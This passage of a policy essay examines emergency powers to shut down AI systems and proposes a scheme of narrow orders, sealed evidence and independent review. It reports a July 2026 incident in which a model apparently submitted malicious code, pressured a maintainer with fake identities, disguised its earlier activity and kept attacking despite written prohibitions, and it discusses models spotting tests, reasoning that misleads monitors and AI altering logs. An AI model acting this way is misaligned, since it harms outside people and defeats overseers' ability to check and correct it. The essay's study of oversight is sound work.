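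This argument is convincing about the slow danger but weaker about a fast incident. If an AI system in a British data centre were attacking a hospital's network, shutting it down could help the hospital even if the same model was still running in California. An attacker might switch to a foreign copy, but that would take some time.

Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed a similar power. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan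 bill* (2026) describes the shutdown power as limited to certain emergencies. That limit is important because "can cause" describes a system's capability, and in 1981 the United States refused to treat Iraq's capacity to do harm as evidence of a coming attack.

### Preparations in London and Beijing

In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that the British government lacked the powers to deal with an AI disaster such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Its report made 34 proposals, according to TIME. They would let the government, in an emergency, restrict public access to technology companies' models and force the companies to share information. They would also require companies to report serious security incidents and officials to hold regular exercises.

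The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, warned that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might find that the action they needed, "perhaps within hours", was not happening. Like the 45 minutes in the Iraq dossier, those hours start only after a triggering event, and Shaffer Shane openly said they would matter "if something does go really wrong". They are an estimate of how fast a government might have to respond, not a prediction of when a disaster will come.

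China has added AI to an emergency system it already had. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
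3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and ask companies to prepare, watch for trouble, act swiftly and assess their own response afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues think China's rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to specific safety measures that would apply once tests showed a model had a dangerous capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the harm after one starts.

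These Chinese documents set no deadline for a disaster. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because a government that faces few legal limits has little need to claim urgency.

| Proposal | Who would act | Trigger | How long it lasts | Who reviews it | Time to harm claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Congress, by passing a law | None | The pause lasts until safeguards are in place | Congress votes first | No date in the quoted remarks |
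| Sobel's amendment | A minister | A network problem involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | No limit | Parliament gets a report within seven days, and the High Court can review some measures | None |
| The London think tank's proposals | The British government | An AI emergency | TIME mentions no limit | TIME mentions no reviewer | None, but action may be needed "within hours" |
| China's guidelines | Mainly AI companies | An incident, graded by severity | Until recovery is complete | Companies assess themselves | None |

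### Why a slow danger does not justify a fast power

Suppose an AI system will black out a region in six hours, and Congress would need six weeks to pass a law, about as long as the PATRIOT Act took. An official could stop the blackout only by using existing powers. Now suppose the danger is a system somebody will build in four years. That is more than 30 times as long as Congress would need. If Congress still hasn't passed a law by then, it is because the law's supporters haven't won enough votes.

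An emergency power would get round that obstacle by removing the need for votes. Argentina's Supreme Court has ruled that a president may not legislate by decree merely to avoid losing in Congress. The clearest American example of a president using urgency this way is Trump's border wall. By his own account, the wall was not urgent. Goitein quotes him as saying he could build it "over a longer period of time" but would "rather do it much faster".

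The powers suited to a fast incident would do little about a slow danger. Shutting down one system for a week could stop an attack in progress, but it would delay a danger four years away by a week at most. For a longer delay, officials would have to extend the order to every developer and keep it in force for years. They would then be imposing the permanent regulation that the legislature had declined to pass, without legislative debate or amendment.

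Supporters of emergency action can fairly reply that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. If a company were about to finish an AI system that nobody could later switch off, it would be too late to act once the harm began. Governments have made this last-window argument about Iran's nuclear programme, and it needs the same evidence here. Officials would have to name the system, say when it would become uncontrollable, and explain why legislators could not pass a law in time. If they could do that, the slow danger would have become urgent, and a temporary power limited to that system would be reasonable.

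General warnings don't meet that standard, even from people who know the technology well. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improved itself without restraint. His warning is a reason to pass a law, but it doesn't include a date.

These objections don't apply to Sanders's bill, which leaves the decision with Congress. A slow danger can justify hearings, priority on the agenda and even a shortened debate. Legislators who keep putting off a serious problem can turn it into a real emergency, as ministers did with data retention in 2014.

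### Powers that already exist

A government that asks for a new power should be able to say what it can't do with the powers it has. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month. This weakens any claim that Europe has no authority to act, though it doesn't prove that the Commission could block a model within hours.

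In the Commons debate of 16 June, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah argued that Britain depends too heavily on foreign technology, and mentioned a recent American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. The decision shows that the US government had some means of restricting a model before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, though restricting foreigners' access is easier to justify legally than shutting a model down for everyone.

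In Britain, the bill that Sobel wanted to amend would already let ministers issue directions for national security purposes. Ministers can also make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, if they meet its conditions.

Governments have also begun to require early warning of incidents. Zhang and colleagues describe the main deadlines:

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for reporting |
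|---|---|---|
| California law | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York law | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show some other way that they comply with the law behind it. If officials first hear of an incident two days after it begins, they may be too late to help, even with the power to act within hours.

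Shaffer Shane's best point is that legal authority may be useless. He told TIME that ministers might pull their levers and find them "not really attached to anything". A minister can't enforce a shutdown if the system has no off switch or nobody knows whom to call. This is a good argument for the practical parts of the proposals, such as Sobel's secure communication channels and regular exercises, and Lieu and Moran's requirement that developers be able to shut their systems down. It is a weaker argument for giving ministers wider discretion over when to use their powers.

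### Frazier's warning and the reply

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published on the Cato Institute's blog in October 2026, Kevin Frazier objected to the growing interest in emergency powers over AI. He warned that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to use such powers before any emergency has happened. Four days later, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Frazier argued that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would order an AI shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

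Public opinion makes the warning somewhat more credible. After a series of incidents with "rogue" AI in the summer of 2026, a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development. An official could win their support without naming a specific incident or date. Israel's interrogation rules loosened in a similar way, from covering a bomb about to explode to covering one days away.

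One argument for legislating in advance is that a crisis is the worst time to design a power. TIME quotes Shaffer Shane as saying that ministers without a plan will be "scrambling to find levers". Parliament passed Britain's 1974 terrorism law in two days, using plans that the Home Office had kept to itself. Legislators who debate a shutdown power before anyone needs it can decide what triggers it, how long it lasts and who reviews it. During an attack, they would probably have to accept whatever the government had drafted.

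It isn't clear whether having such a power would make officials more likely to use it. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, which supports Frazier, although this is only a correlation. But no British government has used the sweeping powers of the Civil Contingencies Act in more than 20 years, though that Act has strict conditions and a short time limit.

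The reply is therefore convincing only if calm drafting produces limits. Sobel's amendment came when nobody had to hurry, yet it has no expiry date and no test of how imminent the harm must be. Frazier's warning applies strongly to a power that officials could use based on a forecast, and much less to one that requires an incident already under way and ends after a week without a vote. Adding those limits now would not delay the response to an attack.

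### Whether anyone has manufactured an AI deadline

As of early December 2026, nobody has shown that any official has manufactured a deadline for an AI emergency. Most of the claims so far contain no deadline. The governments making them have also behaved differently from those that exaggerated threats to win new powers. The British government turned down a power that MPs and peers wanted to give it, and the Trump administration played down the autumn's outages when it could have used them to justify declaring an emergency.

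This is limited reassurance, because the evidence about the Gulf of Tonkin took about four decades to come out. Officials can also be wrong when they say there is no emergency, as Britain's were in early March 2020. Giella reports that members of Congress want Trump to bring back the Biden-era Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate the outages.

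## How to test a claim that an AI emergency leaves only hours

Investigators could find out what happened in an AI incident much faster than they did after the Gulf of Tonkin. In 1964, sailors there saw radar contacts appear and vanish in a storm, and nobody could rerun that night to find out what had caused them. AI systems usually log their actions, often with the written reasoning behind them. Engineers can also restart a system from a saved point, change one fact and see whether it behaves differently.

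But a company usually owns the logs. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Companies and officials may have good reasons to keep some of it secret, and few outsiders are qualified to interpret it.

### Replaying the July incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running a hacking exercise for AI models on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the team running the exercise began reviewing the logs within minutes. They found that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and later learned that it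 had used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed because a human maintainer spotted the code and refused it.

Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Over the following days they reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. The model had edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the code, but the reviewers could still reconstruct what it had done.

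The alert came late. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI admitted that its security team was relying on general monitoring rather than monitoring built for the exercise. AISI itself had also enabled internet access and disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as was standard in its tests.

Explaining the model's behaviour took until 23 October, 87 days after the alert. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so a possible innocent explanation was that it attacked them because it took them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

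On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they restarted the model from this edited summary. A simulator with no internet connection answered its commands, so this time the model could not harm anyone.

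Adding facts did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking, as it should have if the innocent explanation were right. With about four added facts, the model usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every trial even with 16. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where their own answers acknowledged the harm.

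The last result matters to an official considering an emergency order, because telling a system to stop is the mildest alternative to cutting it off. In the replay, a written prohibition reduced attacks from every trial to about one in eight, which is a big improvement but not reliable enough to protect a power grid. With only 25 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

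Replays work less well on newer models, which more often detect that they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. The later models also raised the possibility of a test much more often in their reasoning, so they may have behaved better only because they suspected one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about what explains the improvement. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay. In the wider test, its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

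A model's written reasoning can also mislead the people who check it. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid inference, and every one supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Such one-sided errors are a warning sign in a model's reasoning, as they are in an intelligence file. Anthropic's own monitoring would probably have missed a similar attack inside the company, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify the attack. Anyone testing a claim about an AI system therefore needs to check both its commands and its explanation.

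### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic left some material out of the public version of its August 2026 risk report, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, read the internal version. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that there was a low risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

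Anthropic had a decent reason for leaving such examples out, since a list of gaps in monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But readers of the public version couldn't tell how much the missing examples mattered. Members of Congress were in a similar position in October 2002, when the administration released its case on Iraq without the dissents.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. In November METR published a second investigation, into how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It had much wider access this time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

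According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A government could use the same arrangement in an emergency. If officials have to hide a source, an independent reviewer can still tell the public how much of the case depends on hidden evidence.

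An outside review can also expose gaps in a company's own search. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting files for METR, an outside reviewer, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and the company found no other incident as serious.

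METR has been the outside investigator for Anthropic's break-ins and its risk report, and AISI is also sharing the transcripts of the July incident with METR. One group doing so much of this work suggests that there are few qualified reviewers. The Anthropic agreement covering the break-ins gave METR an initial eight weeks, but a government with six hours wouldn't have time to negotiate access first.

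### Whether reporting deadlines would produce evidence in time

The table compares two of the legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents with how quickly people have responded to real alerts.

| Time after the alert or discovery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | A person starts reviewing an OpenAI agent that a monitor has flagged |
| Within 1 hour | AISI stops its runs and isolates the machines |
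| About 2.5 hours | OpenAI stops its agent |
| 6 hours | The deadline in the invented case below |
| 24 hours | California's deadline for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 2 days | The EU code's deadline for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 87 days | AISI publishes its replay |

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Zhang and colleagues note. If a company used the full 24 hours, its report would arrive 18 hours after a six-hour deadline. The EU's two-day limit is better suited to the investigation afterwards. California also requires only a short description of the incident, which would not give anyone enough information to check a minister's account.

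The California and EU reporting deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, which may be long after it begins. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic failed to run the filters that block help with biological weapons on a large set of conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the gap. The gap wasn't necessarily a reportable incident, but a company that can overlook missing filters for eleven months could also overlook an incident it has to report.

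Requiring companies to preserve logs would help more than shortening the deadline from 24 hours to 12. The OpenAI case in the table comes from *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), in which Rein argues that today's systems are still bad at hiding what they do. That may not last, so Rein wants companies to protect their logging tools as critical security systems. If an AI system can alter its own logs, reviewers may be checking falsified records.

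### An invented case: three requests and six hours

Suppose a minister tells parliament at noon that an AI system has broken into the network controlling a regional power grid, and will cut off the electricity at 6 p.m. Grid engineers found the scheduled commands at 11 a.m. and traced them to one data centre. The fastest that parliament could pass a law is three days. The minister asks for:

- an order isolating that data centre from the internet;
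- a power to shut any data centre for 90 days;
- a power to compel every AI company to give the government access to its models.

Most legislators would find it hard to vote against the package with a deadline approaching. The questions that courts ask about urgency help distinguish the parts that are urgent from those that are not.

| Question | Isolate one data centre | Shut any data centre for 90 days | Access to every company's models |
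|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials know earlier? | No, they learned at 11 a.m. | Yes, the ministry drafted this power last spring | Yes, the ministry has wanted this for two years |
| Did they act as if time were short? | Yes, engineers are on their way | No, the draft stayed in a drawer | No, they never introduced a bill |
| Could parliament act in time? | No | Yes, once the known source is isolated | Yes |
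| Does the power match the deadline? | Yes, it can cut the connection before 6 p.m. | No, it lasts 360 times as long as the six hours | No, nobody could examine every model by 6 p.m. |
| What evidence did officials record? | The scheduled commands and the trace | Nothing about any other site | Nothing about any other company |

Only the isolation order depends on the six hours. Once engineers have cut the connection, waiting three days to debate the other two powers adds little to the chance of a blackout.

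The minister's best reply is that the system may have copied itself to other data centres. If officials find traffic to a second site in the logs, they can isolate that site too, with another narrow order. If they find no evidence of a second site, the minister wouldn't know which data centre to shut, even with the power to shut any of them.

The case for immediate access to every company's models is weaker, because AISI needed 87 days to investigate one model's behaviour, even with the developer's co-operation. Officials do urgently need to preserve the logs at the data centre and examine the model running there, but the isolation order can require both.

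The minister may not be able to prove the claim by 6 p.m. If no check could finish before the deadline, waiting amounts to refusing. In that case, with *q* the chance that the claim is true, *L* the harm from the blackout and *K* the cost of isolating the data centre, the order is worth making if

*q* × *L* > *K*

Assume that isolating the data centre would prevent the blackout. If the blackout would do 1,000 units of harm and isolation would do 5, a half-percent chance that the claim is true is enough to justify the order. If hospitals and banks depend on the data centre and isolation would do 200 units of harm, the claim needs to be at least 20 percent likely. A narrow order can therefore be right on weak evidence, but officials need to know what else it would switch off.

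### Six steps from order to review

The scheme proposed below lets the minister act before the deadline and brings in other people as soon as there is time. Governments and institutions have tried some of its parts.

| When | Step | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A narrow, reversible order | AISI isolated its own machines within an hour. Letting a minister order this at a private data centre on these terms is a proposal |
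| Within the hour | A sealed record of evidence and dissent | Governments keep cabinet papers and intelligence dissents. Sealing them at the time of an AI order is a proposal |
| Within 24 hours | An independent technical check | AISI has done fast reviews of its own systems, and METR has done slower reviews of a company. A one-day check of a minister's claim is a proposal |
| Within 7 days | A vote in the legislature | Britain's Civil Contingencies Act sets this limit, but no government has used the Act |
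| On day 7, if no vote approves it | Automatic expiry | Italian decree-laws lapse this way after 60 days |
| Within 90 days | A published review of the deadline | Canada held a public inquiry into its 2022 emergency. Routinely comparing stated deadlines with the logs is a proposal |

The minister's order names the data centre, the connection to cut and the harm expected. Nobody may delete the model. The operator copies the logs and keeps the machines running, because turning them off can erase evidence held in memory.

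The minister writes a sealed record of the deadline, the evidence for it and the name of anyone who disagrees. An official outside the ministry then publishes the record's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. The record can stay secret, but if anyone alters a single word, the code will no longer match. A published fingerprint would have exposed the War Department when it replaced General DeWitt's report in 1943.

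A fingerprint can't show that the file was complete to begin with. The NSA's chronology of the Tonkin crisis would have passed this test even though it left out 53 of the 59 relevant reports. Each agency that advised the minister should therefore deposit its own file.

A technical check of the logs may establish within a day whether the AI system sent the commands, when they were due to run and whether they could have cut off the power. Reviewers who are already on call may be able to answer the first two questions before 6 p.m. Explaining why the system attacked will take longer than a day. If the reviewers can't confirm the minister's account within the day, the minister must lift the order or publish a reason for keeping it.

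Chatham House proposes that governments form rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes and rehearse with them. It also wants emergency powers that activate automatically when preset conditions are met. Preset conditions would make it harder for a minister to stretch the definition of an emergency. Automatic activation is riskier because a faulty sensor could trigger it, so the scheme leaves the order to a person.

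Legislators receive the reviewers' findings and the dissents, in closed session if necessary, and vote only on whether to continue the isolation order. The other two powers go through ordinary procedure. If the vote fails or never takes place, the order ends, and the minister can't reissue it on the same evidence. Italian governments once kept lapsed decrees in force by reissuing them.

When officials prevent a human attack, nobody can be sure when it would have come. In this case, the commands that never ran would still be in the logs, with the time set for each. Reviewers could compare those times with the minister's 6 p.m. deadline and use a replay to test whether the commands would have worked. After enough reviews, researchers could begin to estimate how often officials are right about deadlines.

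### Objections to the scheme

#### A true emergency without proof

Sometimes the only evidence will be a secret source or an expert's hunch. Under the scheme, the minister can still isolate a named data centre at once and needs only to record the evidence, however weak it is.

The scheme handles a vaguer warning badly. If intelligence suggested that copies of a dangerous system were about to attack from dozens of unknown sites, narrow orders might come too late, and the minister would have to ask the legislature for a broader power that same day. Congress authorised force within a day of debate in September 2001, so this is possible, but legislators might wrongly refuse, which is a real weakness of the scheme. Without this requirement, though, a minister could use vague evidence to obtain the broadest power.

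#### A captured or mistaken reviewer

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

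Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its autumn reviews. In them, METR criticised Anthropic's monitoring and questioned its judgment about a warning threshold, which is hard to reconcile with complete capture. In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto their published analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026). But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and in an emergency reviewers need a legal right to see the evidence.

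AISI has a different conflict of interest. It belongs to a government department, so if it checked a minister's claim, the government would be checking itself. AISI was frank about its own mistakes in July, but contradicting a minister during a crisis would be harder. The legislature should choose at least one of the reviewers before any emergency.

A second reviewer also reduces honest mistakes, provided the two don't rely on the same incomplete evidence. If each independently catches two in three false claims, together they catch eight in nine. But a second reviewer doesn't help if both work from logs that are missing the crucial file. Because reviewers can also wrongly reject a true claim, the scheme doesn't let them cancel the order themselves.

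#### Companies with an interest in the answer

The data centre's owner will want to reopen. The model's developer may prefer to blame a misconfigured test, and a competitor may gain from a longer shutdown. Even a company acting in good faith may withhold evidence to protect trade secrets, as Anthropic did in November.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by collecting evidence from organisations with different interests. In the invented case, the grid operator has a record of the commands it received, and the internet provider has a record of the traffic. If those records agree with the data centre's logs, reviewers can rely less on the developer's account. It is harder to do without the developer's help when reviewers want to restart the model or read its full reasoning. The order should therefore require the company to help with both, while reviewers keep its trade secrets confidential.

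#### A government that ignores the expiry date

An expiry date is weak if someone has to make the government obey it. In 2026, for example, Congress passed a resolution against the war with Iran, and critics accused President Trump of defying it. So the law should let the data centre's owner reconnect on day eight without asking permission or risking a penalty. Sobel's amendment would instead make the owner meet conditions before reopening.

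If the government still tried to keep the site closed, the owner could ask a judge for a temporary order. In 2025, an American judge took about a week to block the deployment of troops to Portland. No statute can stop a government willing to put soldiers at the door and defy the courts, but that government would be breaking the law openly instead of relying on an emergency that had never officially ended.

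#### An order that cannot be undone

An order to disconnect a data centre can do permanent harm even if engineers can reconnect the site in minutes. For example, a patient could die because a hospital lost access to its records. Before signing the order, the minister should ask the operator which essential services depend on the site, and leave those connections open if engineers can do so safely. If they can't, the threshold for *q* is higher, so the minister needs stronger evidence.

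Some measures, such as deleting a model, should never be part of the first order. Deletion would permanently destroy both the company's property and the best means of finding out whether the minister was right.
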